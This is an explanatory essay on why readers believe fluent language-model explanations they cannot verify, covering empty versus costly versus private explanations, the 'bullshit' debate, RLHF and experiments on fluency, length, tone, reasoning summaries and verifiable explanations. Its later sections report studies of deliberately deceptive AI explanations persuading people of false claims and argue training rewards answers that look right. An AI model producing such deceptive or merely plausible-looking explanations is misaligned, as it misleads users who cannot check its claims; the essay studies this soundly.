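# Why readers believe fluent language-model explanations they cannot check

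## What makes an explanation uncheckable

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting, a piece at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. Companies offer them as chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people ask them about medicine, law, software and other subjects. The assistant usually gives an explanation with its answer. Here, "explanation" means any text that supports the answer: a justification written afterwards, a reasoning trace (intermediate text that the model generates before its answer, which may or may not reflect how it computed the answer), or a summary of such a trace.

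Language-model explanations tend to have clean grammar, a measured tone and an expert's vocabulary whether or not the answer is right. Readers need to know the field to check the contents, and most ask because they don't. Some explanations contain almost nothing that even an expert could test.

### One question, three answers

Take an ordinary question: why does honey keep for years? Here are three answers, all invented for comparison.

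> Answer A: Honey is about 17% water, and dissolved sugar makes most of that water unavailable to microbes. Its water activity, which measures available water on a scale from 0 to 1, is between 0.5 and 0.65. Most bacteria need about 0.90 and most moulds about 0.70. Honey is also acidic, at pH 3.2 to 4.5. If it takes up water, an enzyme from the bees starts to make hydrogen peroxide, which kills microbes.

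> Answer B: Honey's impressive shelf life reflects a complex interplay of natural factors. Together, these may generally discourage spoilage, although the outcome can depend on the particular honey and on storage conditions.

> Answer C: Honey keeps because it is strongly alkaline. Bees mix calcium carbonate from their wax glands into the nectar, which raises its pH to about 9.2, and the bacteria that spoil food stop growing above pH 8.5. Fine filtering removes the carbonate, so filtered honey spoils within about six months.

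Published sources support Answer A. Its figures for water activity match those in *The role of honey in the ecology of the hive*, which also puts the best water content at around 17%, since sugar-tolerant yeasts can ferment honey above that level. *Antibacterial Potency of Honey* gives the same range of acidity. Answer A ties the peroxide to added water because the enzyme that produces it, glucose oxidase, is inactive in undiluted honey. Reviewers disagree about why it is inactive. *Antibacterial Potency of Honey* attributes this to the acidity, while *Reactive Oxygen Species (ROS)-Mediated Antibacterial Oxidative Therapies* attributes it to the lack of free water. A reader would find this dispute by checking Answer A but not by starting from Answer B.

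Answer C is wrong from its first sentence, because honey is on the acid side of neutral.

The three answers differ in how many checkable claims they contain. A checkable claim is specific enough that some obtainable evidence would show it false, and Answers A and C consist almost entirely of such claims. The effort of checking a claim is the time, skill and access that a given reader needs to test it. Testing the claim about alkalinity takes a strip of test paper and a minute. Testing the claim about water activity takes a laboratory meter, or an hour with the research literature. This effort depends on the reader, so one person may easily check a sentence that another cannot. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on the explanations that models generate for their own decisions, gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where a lay reader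 may find technical terms convincing and a doctor may spot the flawed reasoning behind them.

Fluency is how easily a text reads, whether or not it is true. All three answers are fluent, and B is perhaps the smoothest because it has no numbers to slow the reader. B also has the most hedges ("may", "generally", "can depend"), which are words or phrases that weaken the writer's commitment to a claim. Hedging can be justified, as in Answer A, which uses "about" and "most" because honeys and microbes vary. Calibration is a separate matter of whether a writer's hedges match how often the writer is right.

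A text is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities, and Answer B rules out few. Answer A would be wrong if honey had a pH of 7 or a water activity of 0.9. In Answer B, "interplay" seems to exclude a single cause and "natural" seems to exclude an additive, but "may generally" removes most of that restriction. The last clause would cover even a jar that spoiled within a week. The rest of the answer could stay the same if "honey" were replaced with "vinegar" or "dried beans".

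An explanation can be informative without being true. Answer C rules out a great deal but is false. A grader who looked only for false statements would fail it and pass Answer B, which is true but says little.

### Empty, costly and private

"Uncheckable" can mean three different things, and arguments about language models go wrong when they slide from one to another.

No reader can check an empty explanation, such as Answer B, because it rules out almost nothing. Even a food chemist with a full laboratory would have nothing to measure.

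Other text makes testable claims that are too difficult for a particular reader to test. Someone reading Answer C on a phone in a shop would struggle to check it, but could do so easily at home with a pack of test strips. The difficulty depends on both the text and the reader's situation, so a better tool or a direct link to the evidence can remove it. Neither helps with empty text, which makes no testable claims and would have to be rewritten.

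The remaining kind is private because it is about how the model reached its answer, and the reader cannot see that computation. Suppose the assistant adds to Answer A, "I considered preservatives first and ruled them out." Testing honey would not show whether that sentence is true. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people or resembles human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models' explanations of their own answers are faithful, mainly because a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to any information about that process.

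This argument is based on how the systems work, but specialists also have partial tests. They can remove the words that an explanation presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues think these tests are unreliable for language models. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, removing a comma can change the answer, and a model may keep labelling a text as positive or negative after a researcher has deleted every word that carried the sentiment. That last result can also count as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. Ordinary readers don't have access to any of these tests.

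### Hallucination, lying and unfaithful reasoning

Of the more familiar faults close to this one, people most often name hallucination. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt, in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk, quotes OpenAI's definition of hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Answer C fits that definition and Answer B doesn't, so a system could hallucinate less without producing any less empty text. It could even reduce hallucinations by producing more empty text.

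Lying is asserting what you believe to be false. A beekeeper who knows the chemistry and recites Answer C to sell unfiltered honey is lying, but his customers could catch him with a test strip. Whether they can check his claim depends on what he says and what equipment they have, not on what he believes.

An explanation is unfaithful if it misdescribes the computation that produced the answer. The answer can still be correct, and the explanation can contain plenty of accurate, testable chemistry. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation may also faithfully describe the reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

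### Is it bullshit?

Empty text most closely resembles bullshit, in the technical sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in a 1986 essay. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces the central passage. The liar and the bullshitter both pretend to be telling the truth, but the liar hides that he wants his audience to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides that the truth of his statements is "of no central interest to him". His statements need not be false. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a crowd that they make their town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is true.

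In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit, which they define as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They object to the term "hallucination" because it suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and misperceives it. An utterance is hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit otherwise. They argue that models produce at least the soft kind, whether or not they have intentions. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it has no intention to convey truths. If it has something like intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that passes for human writing. Many of its sentences will be true in either case, because people write more true sentences than chance would give, but the philosophers reply that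 a human bullshitter often gets things right too.

An obvious objection, which Fisher develops, is that a system without aims cannot be indifferent to anything. If indifference is a state of mind, a mindless program can't be in it. Hicks and his co-authors avoid this by taking indifference to mean having no attitude to truth. Fisher accepts that meaning but finds the same problem with the idea that a program says anything, since on the usual view saying something requires intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi", without anyone having spoken.

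Fisher fixes this by dropping the speaker from the definition. In her version, a model bullshits when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with claims it has not first assessed for truth. The question is then about how a system works rather than about minds, so the answer can differ from system to system. In October 2023 she prompted ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it generated a cheerful story with photographers and a soaked but smiling Major. In November it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its possible outputs in the meantime. Two conversations are thin evidence for that, because answers vary so much between runs, but they illustrate the kind of difference that would decide whether a model bullshits under her definition.

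Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, gives a different argument against the premise that language models are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps a walker find north. A next-word predictor can similarly track truth indirectly: after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable word is also the one that makes the sentence true. Routledge concludes that calling the model indifferent is misleading. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that readers need to know how well the output tracks the truth on their particular question, which the label "bullshit" does not help them judge.

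The definition of soft bullshit doesn't help with the honey answers either. Wyatt, drawing on an objection by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, compares two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five nonexistent articles on theories of truth. In the other, Claude writes a mock referee's report that identifies real flaws in a draft. If every output of a language model is soft bullshit, then both of these are, and so are Answers A, B and C whenever a model generates them. A definition based only on the process cannot separate good outputs from bad ones. Gunkel and Coghlan also note that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, which makes it harder to maintain that language models are wholly indifferent to it.

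Wyatt therefore prefers definitions based on the output, starting with Florian Cova's. On Cova's account, an assertion is bullshit if it seems at first sight to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find that it contributes much less. His example is a French menu that lists sardines in oil as the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The definition comes close to describing what is wrong with Answer B. It fits text that is hard to check less well, because Cova's closer look requires only basic knowledge and easily accessible information, which readers of such text lack.

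The menu also shows that a text can be empty even if its writer cares about the truth. Whoever wrote it meant the names to match the dishes, and an experienced diner could guess what was coming. Likewise, a conscientious food scientist might write Answer B because she cares so much about the truth, and is so afraid of overclaiming, that she commits herself to nothing. Specific text can also be produced with indifference to the truth. In *The BS-Meter*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write scientific articles to fit the titles of real papers in *Nature*, and the results included tables of fabricated data, which are about as specific as text can be. A student who bluffs through an exam by reciting Answer A from a half-remembered label is also indifferent to the truth, but the answer is informative and happens to be right.

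*Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats emptiness and indifference to truth together. It counts empty rhetoric as one form of bullshit, alongside paltering (true but misleading statements), and proposes a Bullshit Index to quantify a model's indifference to truth. But emptiness is a property of the text, so a reader can look for it without settling whether the model is indifferent to truth.

### How a chat model learns to answer

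The dispute over indifference raises the practical question of what developers reward. A chat model's training begins with next-word prediction. Developers run the model over vast amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Fisher's example is "The dog barks at the", where "cat" and "postman" are likely continuations, and a random element selects among the candidates. This training favors true statements only indirectly, because people write that the capital of France is Paris far more often than they write that it is Berlin. Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Trevisan and colleagues treat that training as part of a separate layer whose details companies keep largely secret. One well-known part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare alternative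 answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how much people would approve of an answer. The chat model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the score predicts approval, no step requires anyone to check a factual claim, such as the pH of honey.

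*The Polite Liar* (2025) concludes from this that RLHF makes indifference to truth structural. It argues that the indifference is in the reward and doesn't require a mind, because fluency, helpfulness and tone earn approval while "truth carries no gradient". This is too strong as a description of the mechanism. A rater who knows that honey is acidic will mark Answer C down, and the reward model can learn from that. The training signal reflects truth as far as raters can recognise it, but when checking takes too much effort, they are in the same position as any other reader.

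### Five premises

Five premises underlie the worry that text from language models looks right more often than it is right. The evidence could support some of these premises and refute others.

1. Readers who cannot check a text go by its form. "Uncheckable" here means costly: the claims are testable, but not by this reader. The same sense applies to specific figures and citations that readers leave unopened.
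2. Form says little about whether the content is correct. This again concerns costly text. If polish were a good sign of a right answer, going by it would be a sensible habit.
3. Hedges do not reliably repair this. A hedge helps a reader if it turns up more often on wrong claims than on right ones. The claims in question are mostly costly, though enough hedging makes a text empty.
4. Common scores miss empty text. A count of false statements finds none in Answer B.
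5. Training and tests reward what looks right. Both empty and costly text matter here, since raters and automated judges may be unable to afford a check, and an empty answer gives them no error to mark down.

Whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings matters only when someone offers a reasoning trace as evidence of how the model reached its answer. For most purposes, a reader can ignore those workings and ask whether the explanation helps to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Attempts to build more checkable explanations mostly focus on claims that can be tested but take too much effort, and try to make the test easy enough for the reader to do.

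## What readers go by when they cannot check

Readers accept many wrong answers from language models, but that alone does not show that they judge answers by how they are written. Someone who trusted every answer from a mostly reliable assistant would accept all its mistakes without reading the explanations. To test whether the writing itself affects belief, a researcher has to change how a text is written while keeping its evidence the same, and see whether people believe it more. Psychologists have run such experiments on human writing for decades. Experiments on language models are newer, and most change the writing and the content together.

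### Ease of reading

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half the statements named obscure cities, so few students would know the answer. The statements appeared on a white screen, and only the colour of the letters varied. Blue and red letters were easy to see, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students called the hard-to-see statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-see ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. In a later review, *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) include legible handwriting, clear fonts, clean audio and a familiar accent among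 the things that may have this effect.

The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, which a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues put at 0.49. The evidence that wording matters is weaker. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people find trivia truer in concrete words than in abstract ones, but when other researchers repeated the experiment in person with 246 people, the effect was 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. Ease of reading probably does increase belief slightly, but these experiments used single sentences with no argument attached, and such a small effect could not explain why someone accepts a paragraph of false chemistry.

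### Length

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo asked students to consider a proposal for a new compulsory exam, supported by either three arguments or nine. Students who would not have to take the exam had little reason to read closely, so they used the number of arguments as a cue and were more persuaded by nine, even when the arguments were weak. Students who would have to take it were less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three.

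Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models raised readers' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The effect of length was less simple in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with a GPT-5 explanation of between 42 and 150 words. Eight explanations were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the final yes or no but not the reasoning above it. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short explanations, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

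There were only seven wrong items, two or three at each of the three lengths, so one obvious error could have produced the peak at medium length. The margins of error also overlap (36% to 71% for medium, 17% to 49% for long), and the researchers did not vary length separately from content. The result is too weak to justify recommending medium-length answers, but it also doesn't support the idea that every extra sentence makes readers more gullible. It is clearer that participants often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning directly above it. Friedman and colleagues had planted the errors where a careful reader could find them without outside knowledge.

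### The mere presence of a reason

In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz described their classic experiment on empty reasons, in which someone asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier to copy five pages. When the person gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I'm in a rush", 94% did. When the person instead added "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, although this is no reason to jump the queue, since everyone in it has to make copies.

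Popular accounts of the copier study often leave out its second half. When the person asking had twenty pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether or not the request included an empty reason, and 42% agreed when it included a real one. People let an empty reason pass when little was at stake. The groups were small, with about 15 people in each of the five-page conditions, and Valerie Folkes's partial replication in 1985 found that people responded to how good the reason was. The study also measured whether people let a stranger use the copier, not whether they believed what the stranger said.

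Researchers on automated systems borrowed Langer's word "placebic" for explanations that look like explanations but give the user no useful information. Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that these can influence trust in a system. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found placebic explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

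Lukassen and colleagues ran a placebic test on forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Judges estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some saw no written explanation, some saw the one for that week, and some saw one for a different week. Mean confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Accuracy barely changed, at 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% respectively.

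This result only weakly supports a comparison with the photocopier study, because the judges were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people, and the rise for mismatched explanations just missed statistical significance. Mismatched explanations are also full of specific claims, though about the wrong week, so they resemble Answer C about honey more than Answer B.

### Technical vocabulary and obscure sentences

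In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good, and others were circular, only restating the finding. The researchers then added a phrase about brain scans that contributed nothing to the logic. Lay readers and students on a neuroscience course found the circular explanations more satisfying with the phrase than without it, but neuroscience experts did not.

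This finding has held up fairly well. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reproduced it in 2015, and a year later Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor got similar results with other pairs of sciences, for example by adding irrelevant chemistry to an explanation in biology. But in 2013, Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with almost 2,000 people and found that a brain image made an argument hardly any more convincing. So readers seem to be persuaded by words that sound like a deeper level of explanation, which a language model can supply on any subject.

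Some text impresses people without explaining anything. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2015 on how profound people found sentences that a computer had assembled at random from fashionable spiritual words, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the average rating was about 2.6, and roughly a quarter of participants averaged 3 or more. Many later studies have used the same sentences and also found that some people are consistently more impressed than others. But most participants were only mildly impressed, they rated real motivational quotations higher, and people can find a sentence profound without believing it.

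The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 2010 that obscurity can pass for depth when readers already respect an author. They assume a baffling passage must be worth the effort and take their failure to understand it as a sign of how deep it is. Sperber argued this from examples and did not test it. Without prior respect, obscurity seems to backfire. When Daniel Oppenheimer replaced simple words in essays with needlessly long ones in a 2006 study, readers judged the authors less intelligent. Sperber's account therefore applies to chat assistants only as far as users already defer to them. It also fits the assistants' usual style poorly, because a phrase like "a complex interplay of natural factors" is vague but easy to read.

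### Confident tone

Paul Price and Eric Stone showed in 2004 that people choosing between two financial advisers preferred the one who expressed more extreme confidence, and took the confidence as a sign of knowledge. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors believed a confident witness over a hesitant one until they learned that both had made a mistake. The witness who had been sure about the mistaken detail then lost more credibility than the one who had been unsure. Tenney and others later found the same pattern in adults but not in young children. Adults seem to use confidence as a substitute for a track record until they learn how accurate the person has been.

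More persuasive wording does not reliably make people more likely to follow a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions of whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, of similar length and reading level. Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style had a weaker effect, and with the extremely persuasive style reliance tapered off and decisions took longer.

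Accuracy did not differ between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that in some conditions reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. The measured explanation raised reliance more than the extreme version, which suggests that people were not simply responding to a forceful tone. This is more worrying, because chat assistants normally write in a measured tone.

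### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The most informative experiment on these cues in ordinary question answering is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024 to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Average confidence in those 9 answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when people agreed with a correct answer. One participant said that more explanation would make them rely on the answer more.

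In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no style trivia questions with access to an invented assistant called Theta. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had got them right. Theta's answers came from 2024 versions of ChatGPT and of Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. The researchers varied whether an answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half of the answers they saw were wrong. Participants could not search the web on their own or find out which answers were correct.

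| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The right-hand column gives the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that readers judge to be right. It starts high because the researchers chose questions on which the wrong answer seems natural. An explanation on its own raised agreement with right answers by 11 points, multiplying the odds of agreeing by about 1.8. Agreement with wrong answers rose by less than 5 points, perhaps because it was already high.

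Ratings changed far more than agreement did. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the justification for right answers at 2.58 without an explanation and 5.52 with one. For wrong answers the ratings were 2.81 and 5.51. Explanations for right and wrong answers therefore seemed equally good to participants. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer, from 71% to 28%.

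None of this isolates the effect of fluent wording, because an explanation adds claims as well as polish. The researchers also told the model which answer to defend in each explanation, so it argued as firmly for wrong answers as for right ones. They thought these explanations were similar to what the model wrote when it was only asked the question.

Sources on their own cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant, though the 6-point rise by itself was not. Kim and colleagues checked the sources and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model's answer was wrong, people got the question right only 37% of the time if they opened a source, and 24% if they did not. Those who opened one may have been more careful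 to begin with.

Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve did. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the difference might come from the three questions involved. If the contradictions did cause it, readers do use an explanation's content when checking it takes almost no effort. It is easy to see that 213 is about half of 430, and several participants wrote that they had noticed this.

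### Summaries of reasoning

Newer assistants often show some of their reasoning before or alongside the answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users. Their 559 participants each worked through ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from a model that got five right. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw answers with a short summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

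Participants who saw summaries solved 6.11 problems on average, and those who saw only answers solved 6.18. Summaries raised trust, however, from 3.61 to 3.83 on a 5-point scale. Both groups overestimated their performance on average. Those who saw only answers thought they had solved 7.92 problems, and those who saw summaries thought they had solved 8.07. Participants who said they planned and monitored their own thinking while working with AI tended to overestimate themselves slightly more than the others.

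The full-trace group did worst, with 5.46 problems solved and the largest overestimate. That comparison is hard to interpret because the groups used different models. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for this group and GPT-5 for the other two. They picked problems on which both models were equally accurate, but the traces may still have differed in quality as well as length, and only this group had the button.

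Fernandes and colleagues then asked which feelings linked the reasoning to the overestimates. Both kinds of trace made people trust and enjoy the system more. With both feelings in the same statistical model, only enjoyment predicted overestimation. The researchers interpret this as an effect of fluency, in which people feel that a pleasant exchange was also a successful one.

The data do not fully support that interpretation. The enjoyment scale measured interest, excitement and novelty. Ratings on a separate scale for clarity and ease of use, which is closer to fluency, were not reliably higher for summaries than for answers alone. Trust and enjoyment were also strongly correlated (0.65), and both were measured after the task, in the same sitting. It is therefore unclear whether enjoyment caused the overestimates or whether people who thought they had done well enjoyed themselves more.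 Summaries may not need this explanation anyway, because the overestimate was not significantly larger with them than with answers alone. The solid result is that summaries increased trust without increasing the number of correct answers.

### Is it irrational to go by form?

Judging an explanation by its form can be sensible for a reader who cannot check it. Some psychologists argue that people learn to link ease of processing with truth because the two are correlated in ordinary life. Fluency may also have been a sign of competence in human writers, since writing smoothly about water activity and glucose oxidase usually took some study.

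How much a reader should learn from fluency depends on a ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives:

odds of right after reading = odds of right before × (share of right answers that are fluent ÷ share of wrong answers that are fluent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of right explanations by human writers are fluent and 40% of wrong ones are. A reader who starts at even odds that an explanation is right should move to 2 to 1, or 67%, on seeing that it is fluent. If a language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, the same reader should stay at 50%. A reader who keeps the old habit will still move to 67% and be overconfident by 17 points on every such answer. The same arithmetic applies to technical words, length and a confident tone, which are useful cues only to the extent that their frequency differs between right and wrong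 answers.

Checking also takes time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who opened a source spent about two minutes on a question, compared with about one minute for those who didn't. Many people would reasonably skip the extra minute for trivia about South America but shouldn't for a drug dose, and a fluent answer looks much the same in both cases.

The habit of treating ease as a sign of truth can change. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, trained people to associate easily processed statements with falsehood. The habit was harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. Such learning needs feedback, and a person who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject may never find out that the answer was wrong. Even feedback may not be enough. Marusich and colleagues told participants after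 each of 20 decisions whether they had been right, and those who saw neutral explanations still followed the model more often than those who saw none.

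## Whether explanations help readers catch errors

An explanation persuades readers if it makes them accept more answers, both right and wrong, and informs them if it raises their acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers who see only the answers accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If an explanation moves those figures to 75% and 65%, it has only persuaded, because the gap is still 10 points. If it moves them to 75% and 45%, the gap grows to 30 points and readers have become better judges. An explanation can do both at once, and either effect could raise trust or overall agreement, so a study has to report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

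The explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested mostly just persuaded people, because they made people rely on the model more without making them more accurate. People who saw only the model's prediction already followed right predictions more often than wrong ones.

Explanations written to deceive can also persuade people of false claims. Danry and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, collected 23,840 responses from 1,192 people to an AI that was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than deceptive true-or-false labels alone, and more than honest explanations. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a later version in which nearly 600 participants judged news headlines. Explanations with no logical bearing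 on the headline had a weaker effect. Confidence in their own knowledge did not reliably protect people, and in some cases confident people were influenced more.

The difference between deceptive and honest explanations might come partly from measuring how far people changed their minds. Someone who already doubts a fake headline has less room to change their mind when an honest explanation calls it fake than when a deceptive one calls it true. This would not explain the difference between deceptive explanations and deceptive labels, because both push people in the same direction.

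### Problems the reader cannot solve

Readers who can work out an answer don't need the explanation, which makes its effect hard to measure. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

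Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their results allow a check on that phrase. They give the share of right answers that people accepted (recall) and the share of accepted answers that were right (precision). Since half of the answers were right, the acceptance of wrong answers is:

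recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With the answer alone, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so people accepted 60.9 × 46.7 ÷ 53.3 = 53.4% of the wrong answers. The same sum for every condition gives:

| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.4% | 7.5 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 20.7 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 12.6 |
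| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.5% | 16.5 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Pure persuasion explains these figures poorly. A reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. A one-sided explanation raised them by 14 and 5 points. Both more than doubled the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers, which pure persuasion would have left at about 7.5 points.

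Palod and colleagues also say that two-sided arguments were the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. But their own breakdown shows the same pattern for summaries. People accepted 66.0% of right answers with summaries and 60.4% with the answer alone, and they accepted 51.0% and 54.2% of wrong answers respectively. This breakdown differs slightly from the figures behind the table above. Two-sided arguments did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers.

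All of these differences are uncertain. Each condition had at most 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about 14 points, and more if one person's judgements resemble each other. The drop of 6.5 points with two-sided arguments is well below that margin. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with a trace is about as large as the margin, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results. The study is too small to rank the kinds of explanation, but it tentatively suggests that explanations gave these readers some help.

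False trust, the phrase in the title, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that readers accept. If a reader accepts every answer from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, her false acceptance rate is 100% but her false trust is 10%. If she switches to an assistant that is right half the time, her false trust rises to 50%, although she judges answers the same way.

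The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Compared with the answer alone, reasoning traces slightly raised the false acceptance rate but lowered false trust from 47.3% to 41.9%, because people accepted many more right answers. False trust was highest with no explanation, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased it over that baseline. Palod and colleagues attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. If so, the explanations gave them some basis for judging.

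In the same study, participants said after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, even though V3 had written these about another model's answers, and for only 56.5% of R1's own traces. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. The unhelpful traces mostly came with wrong answers, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

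### When the explanation makes checking easy

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone, but that an explanation contributes to this only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is an AI's claim that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only accept the claim or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route from scratch. Some mathematical problems are also easier to check than to solve. It can take a very long time to colour a large network with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring. A valid route proves the AI's claim about the maze, but a route that crosses a wall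 doesn't disprove it, because there may be another route.

Most explanations in earlier research did not let readers check the program's answer. For instance, a program that classified a review as fake would highlight the words that had influenced it. This showed how the program decided, but not whether the review was fake. Fok and Weld think it is largely irrelevant to decision-making whether such descriptions are faithful. For example, a route drawn through a maze can lead the reader to the exit even if it misrepresents how the AI searched.

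They listed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either one alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the pair did not outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In the remaining three the pair did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Two of those three tasks come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which found that explanations offered no benefit over displaying the AI's confidence.

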